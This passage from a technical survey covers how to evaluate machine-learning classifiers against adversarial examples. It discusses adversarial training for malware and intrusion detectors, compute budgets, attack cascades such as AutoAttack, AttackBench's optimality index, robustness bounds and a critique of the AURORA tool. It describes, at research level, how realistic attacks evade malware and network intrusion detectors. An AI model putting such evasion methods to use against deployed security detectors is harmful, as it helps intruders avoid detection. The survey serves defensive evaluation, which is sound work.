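| | EvadeDroid | 59.4% | 65.4% | 84.8% (EvadeDroid) |

Training on JSMA examples gave more protection than training on examples from the realistic attack, EvadeDroid, in four of the eight tests. In one of the four, it gave better protection even against EvadeDroid. With 379 features, however, EvadeDroid's examples gave the best protection against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues also found that networks often became more robust as they raised the share of adversarial examples in training, whereas the results for Windows malware stayed flat.

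The results depended on the model as much as on the attack. On a linear detector with 10,000 features, JSMA training gained at most 2%, while PGD training gained 46% to 53%. But PGD training also lowered the detector's F1 on unaltered apps from 86.1% to as low as 72.6%, whereas training on realistic examples kept it at about 85%. The neural networks lost almost no F1 on unaltered apps with any attack.

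They also attribute the result to feature overlap, saying that training helped when it altered the features the realistic attack would later use. This agrees with the botnet result, but they too examined the overlap after seeing which training had worked.

Engineers can also make the realistic attack faster. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid normally take more than 200 seconds per example, or over 55 hours for 1,000. Bostani and colleagues cut the time to about one second per example by working out in advance how each code change affects the features. PGD and JSMA were still faster, at 0.002 to 0.09 seconds, and training a network on PK-Greedy could take 15 hours per pass through the data.

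### Files that no longer run

Research on Windows malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes gives further evidence that training examples need not be working programs. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues used Greedy, a method that uses gradients to choose bytes that mislead the detector but ignores the file's structure, so the altered program usually breaks. Training on these examples gave some robustness against all three realistic attacks they tested. Training on random code changes that kept the programs working gave none, so targeting the model's weaknesses mattered more in training than keeping the file intact.

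Greedy still gave less protection than working adversarial examples and reduced accuracy on unaltered files. An improved version, GreedyBlock, overcame both problems. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, reports that GreedyBlock was on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate than earlier adversarial training, with 91% less computation. The two slower realistic attacks took 487 and 908 seconds per example, or 135 and 252 hours for 1,000 examples. GreedyBlock imitates the changes those attacks make, so its success does not extend to unrealistic examples in general.

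### When protection does not transfer

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a detector against PGD gave no useful protection against MalGuise, a realistic attack, or vice versa. Their detector converts Windows programs into images, and MalGuise rewrites parts of a program without changing what it does. MalGuise evaded the undefended detector 12.9% of the time and the PGD-trained detector between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, depending on the version. Training on MalGuise examples reduced its evasion rate to 5.1%, but PGD still evaded that detector every time.

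The realistic training took 0.76 hours per monthly update, about as long as PGD training at the smaller of two limits (0.71 to 1.08 hours), because the engineers ran MalGuise only on a small set of recent malware. The attack ran on 30 parallel workers, however, so the time understates the computation used. Attacking the older malware as well raised the total to 18.4 hours and cut detection of unaltered malware from 70.0% to 31.3%.

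Realistic examples can also give poor protection if the attack that produces them is weak. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks that insert the same pieces of harmless code into Android malware but choose them differently. Training on the stronger attack, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the pieces, kept the success rates of both attacks below 17%. Training on the weaker attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the stronger one. The protection also shrank when the attacker gained new pieces of code.

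### Training is not measurement

Adversarial examples that take little compute to generate are useful in training if they make the model more robust, even if they could never exist. They are useful for measurement only if models' scores against them predict their scores against a realistic attack, or at least rank the models in the same order. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only the use in training. They report robust accuracy against TextFooler, PWWS, FENCE and AIMED, but not against DeepWordBug, PGD or MOEVA, so their results cannot show whether the two kinds of score agree. In particular, the botnet result does not justify replacing FENCE with PGD as a test.

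Li and colleagues' results show how a test that takes little compute can mislead. PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, whereas MalGuise evaded it 12.9% of the time. PGD also gave the wrong ranking of the defended detectors. At the larger limit, it evaded the best PGD-trained detector 12.1% of the time and the MalGuise-trained one 100% of the time. Yet MalGuise evaded the PGD-trained detector about twice as often as the MalGuise-trained one (10.2% against 5.1%), although these rates varied considerably from month to month. An engineer who chose by the PGD score would also have picked the detector that caught less unaltered malware, 57.5% instead of 70.0%.

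Quick measurements can predict the results of slow, realistic attacks after calibration. Lucas and colleagues built a formula from quick measurements of a raw-byte detector, including the smoothness of its gradients, its test accuracy and its resistance to an attack that takes about five seconds per file. They fitted the formula to detectors they had already tested with the slow attacks, then used it to predict the results for other detectors. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full results, and finding the most robust detector in a group took 20% to 50% of the usual computation. Fitting the formula still requires results from realistic attacks, and an evaluator would have to check it against such results again for a new type of detector or attack.

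## Dividing a compute budget

An evaluator can save much of a compute budget by running fast attacks on every input and slow attacks only on the inputs that survive. The saved compute can then be used to test more inputs or to attack each one harder. For example, four million queries are enough to test 1,000 inputs with 4,000 queries each or 333 inputs with 12,000 each. If robust accuracy is near 50%, testing 333 inputs gives a more accurate score only when the extra queries per input lower measured robust accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

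### Units of cost

Query counts weight forward and backward passes equally and don't account for the model's size. An evaluator can correct for both by counting operations (additions and multiplications). In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count operations when testing language models. They estimate that a forward pass takes 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens, and that a backward pass takes about twice as many. For a model with a billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, a forward pass takes about 200 billion operations. They report that attacks with equal query counts can differ in computation by orders of magnitude.

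The gap is smaller between attacks that only run an image classifier forwards and backwards. A random search with 5,000 queries runs 5,000 forward passes, while a gradient attack with 5,000 queries, half of them backward passes, uses as much compute as 7,500 forward passes.

Neither unit reliably predicts runtime or memory, as the sparse attacks showed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. In its dense ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, PGD used 1,990 queries per image and took 282 seconds. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, used 1,530 queries but took 712 seconds.

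None of these units includes engineering hours, such as those spent checking the attack code. Such checks are easy to neglect, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it.

### What the attacker pays

An evaluator and an attacker need different amounts of compute. If an attack takes 100 queries per record and succeeds on one record in ten, an evaluator who tests 1,000 records makes 100,000 queries, while an attacker who needs only one success makes about 1,000 on average. But the attacker may have to build a substitute model first, and repeated queries to a real detector may attract attention.

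Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, combine the size of a change and the time taken to find it in one budget:

budget = size of the change + θ × computing time.

The weight θ depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker with ample computing power has a θ of 0, and one in a hurry might have a θ of 2. Suppose one attack needs a change of size 0.3 and takes 0.1 units of time, while another needs a change of size 0.2 and takes 0.2 units of time. The second attack has the lower, and so better, score when θ = 0 (0.2 against 0.3), but the first does when θ = 2 (0.5 against 0.6).

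Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known attacks, and none was the best at every budget. An evaluator who wants to measure the worst case can ignore how long the attacker takes, but one making a claim about intruders who must act within seconds should limit the time per attack and report the limit.

### Running attacks in a cascade

At a fixed size limit, an input counts as an error if any attack in the evaluation succeeds on it. The order of the attacks therefore doesn't affect the score, but it does affect the cost. In the example below, the last attack always takes 4,000 queries:

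| Stage | Inputs | Queries per input | Total queries | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the unaltered input | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| FGSM | 950 | 3 | 2,850 | 350 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 600 | 41 | 24,600 | 100 |
| Strong attack | 500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 50 |

Robust accuracy is 45%, and the evaluation takes about 2.03 million queries. Running the strong attack on all 950 correctly classified inputs would take 3.8 million.

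If an early stage uses c queries per input and succeeds on a share s of inputs, it saves sC queries per input on average, where C is the number of queries the later stages use per input. It is worth running if c is less than sC. For example, running FGSM, which uses 3 queries, before a 4,000-query attack reduces total queries if FGSM succeeds on more than 0.075% of inputs. An early stage that finds no adversarial examples only adds computation, as CAA's gradient attack did on the botnet data.

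Every stage must stay within the same threat model. If FGSM produces an impossible network record, the attack has failed and the original record must go on to the next stage. The evaluator should therefore run validity checks between stages, which takes little time compared with a realistic attack that needs 45 seconds or more per malware file.

A cascade's results also don't show how strong each later attack is, because those attacks run only on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. Running every attack on the same 100 inputs beforehand shows whether any of them is broken.

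### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a ready-made cascade for dense attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators would not have to tune them for each model:

| Attack | Method | Length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss | 100 steps |
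| Targeted APGD-DLR | Pushes towards each of nine wrong classes with a different loss | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change towards each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Searches at random without gradients | 5,000 queries |

If each gradient step counts as two queries, an input that survives all four of AutoAttack's attacks takes at least 8,800 queries. The average is much lower for a weak model. In ℓ2 tests, Scionis and colleagues recorded up to 7,566 queries per input for AutoAttack, but only 195 on a network with no robust accuracy.

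The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), protects against a form of gradient masking. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.98. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The basic DLR loss divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third, so it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

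Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. On another, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44% and AutoAttack's four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. An evaluator who ran only one of the four could have badly overestimated some model's robustness.

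In the one exception, the original evaluators used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 72,000 queries per input. This attack gave a robust accuracy only 0.03 points below AutoAttack's.

AutoAttack needs changes before it can test a typical intrusion detector. The targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-highest logits, which a two-class detector doesn't have. The evaluator can use the difference between the two logits instead. AutoAttack also doesn't account for domain rules and has no ℓ0 version.

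### AttackBench's optimality index

AutoAttack's score does not show how much a stronger attack would lower it. AttackBench estimates this by comparing each attack with the best results from a large pool of attacks. For every input, it records the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit on the size of the change gives one curve for the pool and one for each attack, and no attack's curve can lie below the pool's.

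The optimality index compares the areas under the two curves:

optimality = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_pool).

Here A₀ is the area that would remain if no attack succeeded on a correctly classified input. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on unaltered inputs and the pool brings its accuracy to zero at a limit of 10, so A₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the pool leaves an area of 3 and a single attack leaves 4.5, that attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3) = 75%.

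Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 queries per input. Attacks designed for a fixed limit, such as FGSM, had to search for the smallest limit at which they succeeded. Some averages over five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Norm | Attack | Queries | Runtime in seconds | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 60 | 8 | 62.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD | 1,530 | 712 | 97.5% |
| ℓ0 | VFGA | 406 | 106 | 80.2% |
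| ℓ0 | FMN | 2,000 | 279 | 85.3% |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 1,998 | 292 | 98.4% |

FGSM achieved almost two-thirds of APGD's optimality with 4% as many queries, which supports using it early in a cascade. FMN and σ-zero again used almost the same amount of compute, although they differ in strength.

An attack with an optimality of 98% can still give a robust accuracy more than two points from the true value. The index averages over all size limits, and the pool of attacks may itself miss errors. If every attack in the pool relies on gradients, gradient masking can make them all fail, and the best of them will still score close to 100%.

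### The Adversarial Frontiers ensembles

Scionis and colleagues used this index in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) to decide how many queries each attack in an ensemble should receive. Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it compares the options for giving an attack more queries and picks the one with the largest gain in average optimality per added query. A gain of 0.8 points for 200 queries is therefore chosen over a gain of 1 point for 500. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also built ensembles automatically, but for a single size limit.

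The algorithm produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input for each norm. The sparse ones divide their queries as follows:

| ℓ0 attack | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, first run | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| σ-zero, random restarts | 2,400 | 3,400 | 4,400 |
| σ-zero, aimed at chosen classes | – | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PDPGD, all runs | 600 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| FMN, all runs | 200 | 200 | 300 |

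PDPGD is another iterative attack that looks for the smallest change. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries and resume later.

The extra queries helped most on C15, a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks. Optimality rose from 91.1% with 4,000 queries to 97.0% with 8,000 and 98.2% with 12,000. C15 was one of the 17 models that Scionis's team used to build the ensembles, which could have inflated its result. However, optimality rose almost as much on C16, a similar network held back for testing, from 92.5% to 98.1%. On the other 12 held-back models, the smallest ensemble already reached at least 95.8%.

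Despite these figures, the ensembles may be more than 2% from the worst case on C15. All three ℓ0 attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't faithfully test models that mask gradients. An evaluator testing a network trained against sparse attacks should therefore add the gradient-free Sparse-RS, which found many errors that σ-zero missed on sAT and sTRADES.

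For dense attacks at a single size limit, the ensembles do not clearly improve on AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, they matched or beat it on all 13 held-out models under ℓ2, on 10 under ℓ1 and on only 5 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack also uses far less compute on weak models, because it stops working on an input once an attack succeeds. The ensembles are more useful when the evaluator needs the whole curve across size limits, because AutoAttack needs a separate run at each limit.

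An evaluator can sometimes reject a new model after the smallest ensemble, because more queries can lower a model's curve but never raise it. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000 on the same inputs, another 8,000 queries cannot reverse the order. If the curves are close or cross, the evaluator has to continue.

### More inputs or stronger attacks

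A robustness score also has a sampling error, because the evaluator tests only some of the inputs that the model could meet. If the inputs are a random sample of size n and the measured robust accuracy is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The two ways of spending four million queries compare as follows at 50% accuracy:

| Inputs | Queries per input | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
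|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 333 | 12,000 | 2.7 points | 45% to 55% |

The standard error doesn't account for errors that the attack misses. Those always raise the score, and testing more inputs does not reduce them. Suppose that the 12,000-query attack finds every error and the 4,000-query attack overstates robust accuracy by b points. The typical total error is then √(1.6² + b²) points for the larger sample and 2.7 points for the smaller one, and the two are equal when b is about 2.2.

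In the dense tests by Scionis and colleagues, b was usually smaller than that. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy on any held-back model by at most 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, which tends to favour sparser changes, one ImageNet model fell from 35.2% to 32.0% although its optimality rose by only 1.2 points, so a small gain in optimality can accompany a larger change in robust accuracy at one perturbation limit. σ-zero's results suggest that ℓ0 attacks can need more queries too, since raising its query limit from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered one network's robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

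The evaluator can also split the budget. Running the 4,000-query attack on 750 inputs uses three million queries, and the remaining million allows 8,000 more on each of 125 inputs chosen at random from those that survive. If half of the 750 inputs survive and the longer attack succeeds on 5 of the 125, or 4%, the corrected robust accuracy is 50% × 0.96 = 48%, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. This estimate is more precise than one from testing 333 inputs at full strength, and it still corrects for the weaker attack.

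### A shortened evaluation

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) modified the last layer of existing robust networks and compared each network before and after the change. To save computing time, Wang used 25% of the CIFAR test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100 and left out FAB. Using fewer images and fewer steps cut the number of gradient steps by about 90%.

Wang concedes that the shorter attack misses some borderline inputs and that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those in the public RobustBench ranking. Fewer steps may not explain all of that gap, because the sample of 2,500 images has a standard error of about 0.9 points at 70% accuracy.

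The reported improvements on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect these comparisons because every model faced the same settings. Testing both versions on the same images does reduce the error in the difference between them, since only images on which they disagree contribute to it. If they disagreed on 5% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 points, which is far smaller than the largest reported improvement but slightly larger than the smallest.

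Using the same number of steps is less reassuring, because Wang's modified layer makes gradients less useful and 40 steps may therefore miss more errors on the modified networks than on the originals. Wang added attacks on substitute versions of the model and a gradient-free attack to address this. Running 100 steps on a few hundred of the inputs that survived the 40-step attack on each version would have shown whether the shorter attack missed more errors on one of them.

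### When to stop

An evaluator can check whether an attack was strong enough by trying to break some of the survivors in other ways. If the sample is too small, breaking none of them is weak evidence that the attack was strong enough. A check that breaks none of 100 randomly chosen survivors could still break up to about 3% of all survivors (at 95% confidence).

The evaluator doubles the number of steps and sees whether the score falls. APGD's step sizes depend on the total number of steps, so the longer attack should be a new run rather than a continuation. A stable score is weak evidence on its own, because Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stopped improving after a few steps even though APGD could still raise the loss. They warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

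Restarting an attack from a new point helps when it gets stuck. The evaluator can count how many of the remaining inputs each restart breaks and stop when several in a row break almost none. Restarts can also waste a fixed budget. In AttackBench, one library's APGD scored about 26% optimality under ℓ1, compared with 90.9% for the original code. The library used five starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbation limits.

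For sparse attacks, the value of restarts depends on the algorithm. Sheatsley and colleagues found restarts largely unsuitable under ℓ0, because a random start changes every feature and uses up most of the allowed perturbation. Yet the *Adversarial Frontiers* ensembles use more queries for σ-zero's restarts than for its first run. The difference is probably because σ-zero can set unneeded changes back to zero during the search.

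**Larger limits.** Robust accuracy should never rise as the size limit grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, an attack on images should always succeed, but one attack on the paper-ballot classifiers did not. AttackBench found an implementation of the Brendel and Bethge attack that succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, even without a limit. High robust accuracy under that attack would be weak evidence that a model is robust. For network records, the expected success rate without a limit can be below 100%, because the attacker may be unable to change some features.

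The evaluator tries random noise within the same limit as the attack, which takes one forward pass per attempt. For a sparse attack, each attempt should change a random set of features no larger than the limit allows. If noise causes an error on an input where the attack failed, the attack has missed an error that was easy to find.

This check exposes the gradient masking in the password detector that rounds its output. If each feature of the record (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4) moves by a random amount of up to 0.1, about 2.6% of the resulting records go undetected, so 100 random attempts would find at least one such record 93% of the time. Trying 100 random changes on each of 500 survivors takes 50,000 queries, just over 1% of a four-million-query budget.

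## What the robustness score can show

A model's robustness score against norm-limited attacks can be higher or lower than its robustness to realistic attacks, and the score alone doesn't show which. Evaluators can get an upper bound on robustness to realistic attacks by counting only realistic adversarial examples, and a lower bound by proving that the model makes no errors on a set of inputs large enough to include every realistic attack. In one study, the same intrusion detector scored from 13 to 83 out of 100, depending on which attacks the evaluators used and how they combined the results.

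### Two mistakes that can cancel out

For each test input, let B be the set of altered inputs within the norm limit, and V the set of those an attacker could really produce, whether or not they are within the limit. The model is robust over a set if it classifies every input in it correctly. R(B) and R(V) are the shares of test inputs for which the model is robust over B and over V.

Suppose V lies inside B. A model that classifies everything in B correctly also classifies everything in V correctly, so R(B) ≤ R(V). An attack that searches B may miss errors, but it can't find one where none exists, so its score A is also at least R(B). These two bounds don't determine whether A is above or below R(V).

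For example, suppose an evaluator tests 100 inputs, and the model is robust over B on 40 of them and over V on 70. Of the 60 inputs with an error somewhere in B, 30 have at least one that an attacker could produce, and the other 30 have only impossible ones. Four attacks might give these results:

| Attack | Inputs with an error found | Score | Inputs with an error found in V | Score counting only those |
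|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search of B | 20 | 80% | 2 | 98% |
| Stronger search of B | 30 | 70% | 5 | 95% |
| Search that finds an error wherever B has one | 60 | 40% | 10 | 90% |
| Search of V only | 27 | 73% | 27 | 73% |

The weak search's 80% overestimates R(V) by 10 points, and the thorough search's 40% underestimates it by 30 points. The stronger search gives the correct 70% only because the errors it missed and the impossible inputs it counted happen to cancel out. An evaluator who doesn't already know R(V) can't tell whether a score is too high, too low or correct.

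Counting only successes in V excludes impossible inputs, so the score can't fall below R(V), although the attack can still miss errors. The thorough search then supports the claim that realistic robustness is at most 90%. This bound is true but not very informative, because the search stopped at the first error it found for each input, even when that error was impossible and a realistic one existed nearby.

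The check has to cover everything that separates V from B. If the evaluator checks only data types and ranges, some of the remaining successes may still be records that no attacker could produce, and the score can again fall below R(V).

Two studies of network and phishing data show how far apart such upper bounds can be. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke rules learned from the data, such as the rule that a UDP flow can't carry TCP flags. Enforcing the rules raised model accuracy by up to 34%, and they concluded that such domains are naturally more robust than images. An earlier study from the same group, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, built the rules into the attack, reached misclassification rates above 95%, and described its domains as no less vulnerable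 than unconstrained ones. The experiments differed, but the results don't contradict each other, because a high accuracy after repair is only an upper bound that a better search can lower.

Upper bounds alone can't show which of two models is more robust. If one model's realistic robustness is at most 73% and another's is at most 90%, the second may still be less robust. To show that the second is more robust, the evaluator needs a lower bound above 73% for that model.

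### Proving a lower bound

A lower bound requires a proof that the model makes no error anywhere in B. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attacks and verification as approaching the true value from opposite sides. Complete verification fails on an input only if B contains an adversarial example, so it gives R(B) exactly, but it is too slow for large networks. Incomplete verification is faster but also fails on some inputs where the model is robust, and it usually can't certify high robustness for networks hardened with ordinary adversarial training.

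*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that verified accuracy holds against every attacker who stays within the norm limit. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof for a set of test inputs doesn't cover any other input.

If V lies inside B, the two kinds of evidence enclose the quantity of interest:

verified share over B ≤ R(B) ≤ R(V) ≤ score counting only successes in V.

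*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the detection rates of two intrusion detectors made of decision trees. The attack could change 42 of the 82 features that describe each network flow. Zaro wrote the search for an evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem for which a solver can either find a solution or prove that there is none. At the main limit, which lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature, one of the detectors, a random forest, detected between 99.8% and 99.9% of attack flows under any permitted change. At a limit that allows roughly fivefold changes, it detected between 98.8% and 99.3%. The upper and lower bounds differ because the solver could not settle some flows.

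Many of the inputs in this search space could not exist. Zaro checked eight identities between features, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. The flows altered by the ordinary attacks broke them 74% to 93% of the time. The lower bound of 99.8% still holds for flows that satisfy the identities, because they are a subset of the flows the solver searched. The upper bound of 99.9% could be too low for them, because the evasions it is based on may break the identities.

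The random forest's lower bound also allows a fair comparison with a neural network. The strongest attack reduced a convolutional network's detection rate to 90.9%, or to 94.3% when Zaro recomputed the dependent features after every step. Both figures are upper bounds and lie well below the forest's lower bound. The forest is therefore more robust within this limit, and this also holds for consistent flows if the recomputed features stayed within the limit.

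For a second neural network, the recomputation lowered detection from 94.6% to 93.2%. An exact search can't find more errors in a smaller set than in the larger set that contains it, so either the search happened to find more errors after the recomputation or some recomputed features fell outside the permitted range.

### When the attacker can go outside the limit

The lower bound no longer holds if V extends beyond B. A model could be robust over B on 40 of 100 inputs but over V on only 10, because the attacker can make larger changes than the evaluator allowed. The upper bound still holds, since any realistic adversarial example the attack finds is a real failure.

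Zaro's limits hold constant every feature that describes the server's replies, because an attacker doesn't control the server. But an attacker who sends different packets will often get different replies, so the resulting flow can lie outside the set that the solver searched.

Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen to see the fight. Other attackers don't start from a given input. A malware author can write any program that does the intended damage, so the share of test files on which an attack succeeds doesn't measure the share of malware authors who would evade detection.

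*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaces distance with the attacker's cost. Its example is a fraud detector that sees a payment's amount and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price but no natural distance. A fraudster may also prefer to raise the amount from $200 to $2,000, a large change that makes the fraud more profitable.

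With a cost limit, the evaluator can restore the lower bound by underestimating what each change costs. If the estimates also cover every kind of change available, B contains everything the attacker can do within the limit, and a model that is robust over B is robust against attackers whose costs are higher than the estimates.

Kireev and colleagues also point out that successful attacks differ in value to the attacker. Suppose 90 fraudulent payments of $200 and 10 of $2,000 reach a detector, and an attack gets only the large ones through. Robust accuracy is 90%, but the fraudsters keep $20,000 of the $38,000.

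A norm limit can approximate real attacks better for one detector than for another, even when both examine the same kind of file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports that defenses designed against feature-space attacks had limited success for detectors that examine a PDF's structure, but worked for detectors that examine its content. Accounting for features that an attacker can't change without breaking the malware improved the defenses for both kinds of detector. An evaluator can also use these features to remove impossible inputs from B, which brings R(B) closer to R(V).

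### AURORA's test of one intrusion detector

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces AURORA, an open-source tool that attacks a model with several methods and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The paper reports a test of a CatBoost model, which is a set of decision trees, on 1,000 network records. The model used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection.

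HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack see only the model's labels and look for small changes that cross the decision boundary. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's outputs. A2PM changes values within the ranges and combinations that it has recorded for each class of traffic. The authors ran the first three both without rules and with a repair step that rounds numbers and leaves one active value in each category. When any wrong label counted as success, the results were:

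| Attack | Rules | Predictions changed | After the realism penalty | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Built in | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 |
| HopSkipJump | None | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 |
| HopSkipJump | Repair afterwards | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 |
| Boundary Attack | None | 68.8% | 0.1% | 420 |
| Boundary Attack | Repair afterwards | 9.4% | 9.4% | 422 |
| ZOO | None or repair | 0% | 0% | 2.2 |

The original table gives 10.2% for the repaired Boundary Attack after the penalty. This must be a mistake, because the penalty can only lower a rate.

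In this test, A2PM, the attack designed for realism, was the fastest and changed the most predictions. It ran more than 1,000 times faster than HopSkipJump. These times exclude the work of specifying which features are categorical and how much A2PM may change the numerical ones.

Without rules, HopSkipJump produced records that no network could generate. It set connection states, which can only be 0 or 1, to values as high as 247,739.

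### Four scores for the same model

AURORA averages the results over all attacks for its standard score and uses only the strongest attacks for its worst-case score:

| Attacks | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| With rules, including A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Without rules | 83 | 73 |

On AURORA's scale, 13 means "not robust" and 83 means "very robust". The formula explains most of the difference:

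score = 100 − (S + M + D) / 3.

S is the share of attacked records that received the label the attacker wanted, M is the share of predictions that changed, and D is the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. AURORA applies its realism penalty to S and M but not to D.

With rules, A2PM is the strongest attack on every measure, and the worst-case score is 100 − (84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62)/3 = 13. Without rules, the score is 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3 = 73. Almost all of the 27 points lost come from D, so they come from impossible records that the penalty was meant to discount. If AURORA also applied the penalty to D, the score would rise to about 99.9.

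A score of 99.9 would follow the same logic as counting only successes in V. It would show that attacks that ignore the rules rarely produce realistic errors, although A2PM finds such errors easily. AURORA presents 83 and 73 as examples of how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks.

A network operator would learn more from a simpler figure, the share of detected attacks that A2PM disguised as benign. The detector labelled 737 of the 1,000 records as attacks, but after A2PM altered them, it labelled 623 of the 737 (84.53%) as benign. If the altered records are realistic, an intruder could hide about five of every six attacks that the detector would otherwise catch.

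### Weaknesses of the AURORA study

**Failed attacks raise the standard score.** ZOO never changed a prediction, probably because of gradient masking in the tree model. Leaving ZOO out would lower the standard score with rules from 65 to about 54 and change the label from "robust" to "moderately robust". An evaluator could raise the score by adding attacks that fail, even though an intruder needs only one successful attack.

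The worst-case score avoids this problem but is still based on the single attack with the highest average success rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each input instead. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 inputs, including 10 that both break, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the per-input method gives 50%.

**The realism threshold limits the distance from the original input but doesn't test whether the changed input is realistic.** AURORA calculates this distance by adding the number of category entries that changed to the straight-line distance between the scaled numbers. The threshold is the sum of the median sizes of the numerical features plus 2 for each categorical feature, because switching a category changes two entries. Here the threshold was about 4.03, of which the medians contributed only 0.03.

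A record can therefore switch both its protocol and its connection state without penalty. The typical distance for HopSkipJump with repair was 4.0, which suggests it often switched both. An intruder guessing SSH passwords can't move the attack to UDP, and the connection state depends partly on the server. The medians are also a strange choice, because the median of a scaled feature doesn't show how far an intruder could change it.

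The penalty for invalid categories applies only to records beyond the threshold. A record that lists two protocols at once therefore keeps its full weight, because only one entry has changed.

When an attack's distance d is more than twice the threshold T, its weight is T/(20(d − 1.5T)). HopSkipJump's distance without rules was 147.22, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and reduces 81.8% to 0.12%. This match suggests that AURORA computes one weight from the median distance of the whole attack. If so, an attack that made slight changes to 60% of the records and absurd changes to the rest would keep its full weight.

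AURORA repairs HopSkipJump's records only after the search has finished, and the repair can undo the error the attack found. The drop from 81.8% to 42.9% may therefore reflect a poor search for valid records more than any robustness in the detector. The paper suggests enforcing the rules at every step in future work.

**Four features and one model are too few.** The records come from GeNIS, a dataset of simulated office traffic and attacks. Its training-ready version has 87 features, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (Silva, Pinto and colleagues, 2025). Using all of them would require A2PM to preserve many relations between them, such as those between packet counts and byte volumes. Silva (2025) also tested a small neural network in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, the dissertation behind AURORA, but the later study covers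 only CatBoost.

AURORA also doesn't explain its mix of records. It describes its sample as random, but benign traffic makes up 26.3% of the sample and only 7.4% of the dataset that Silva and colleagues describe. AURORA may have used a different version of the dataset. The mix matters because M and D combine all the classes, and some classes are easier to attack than others.

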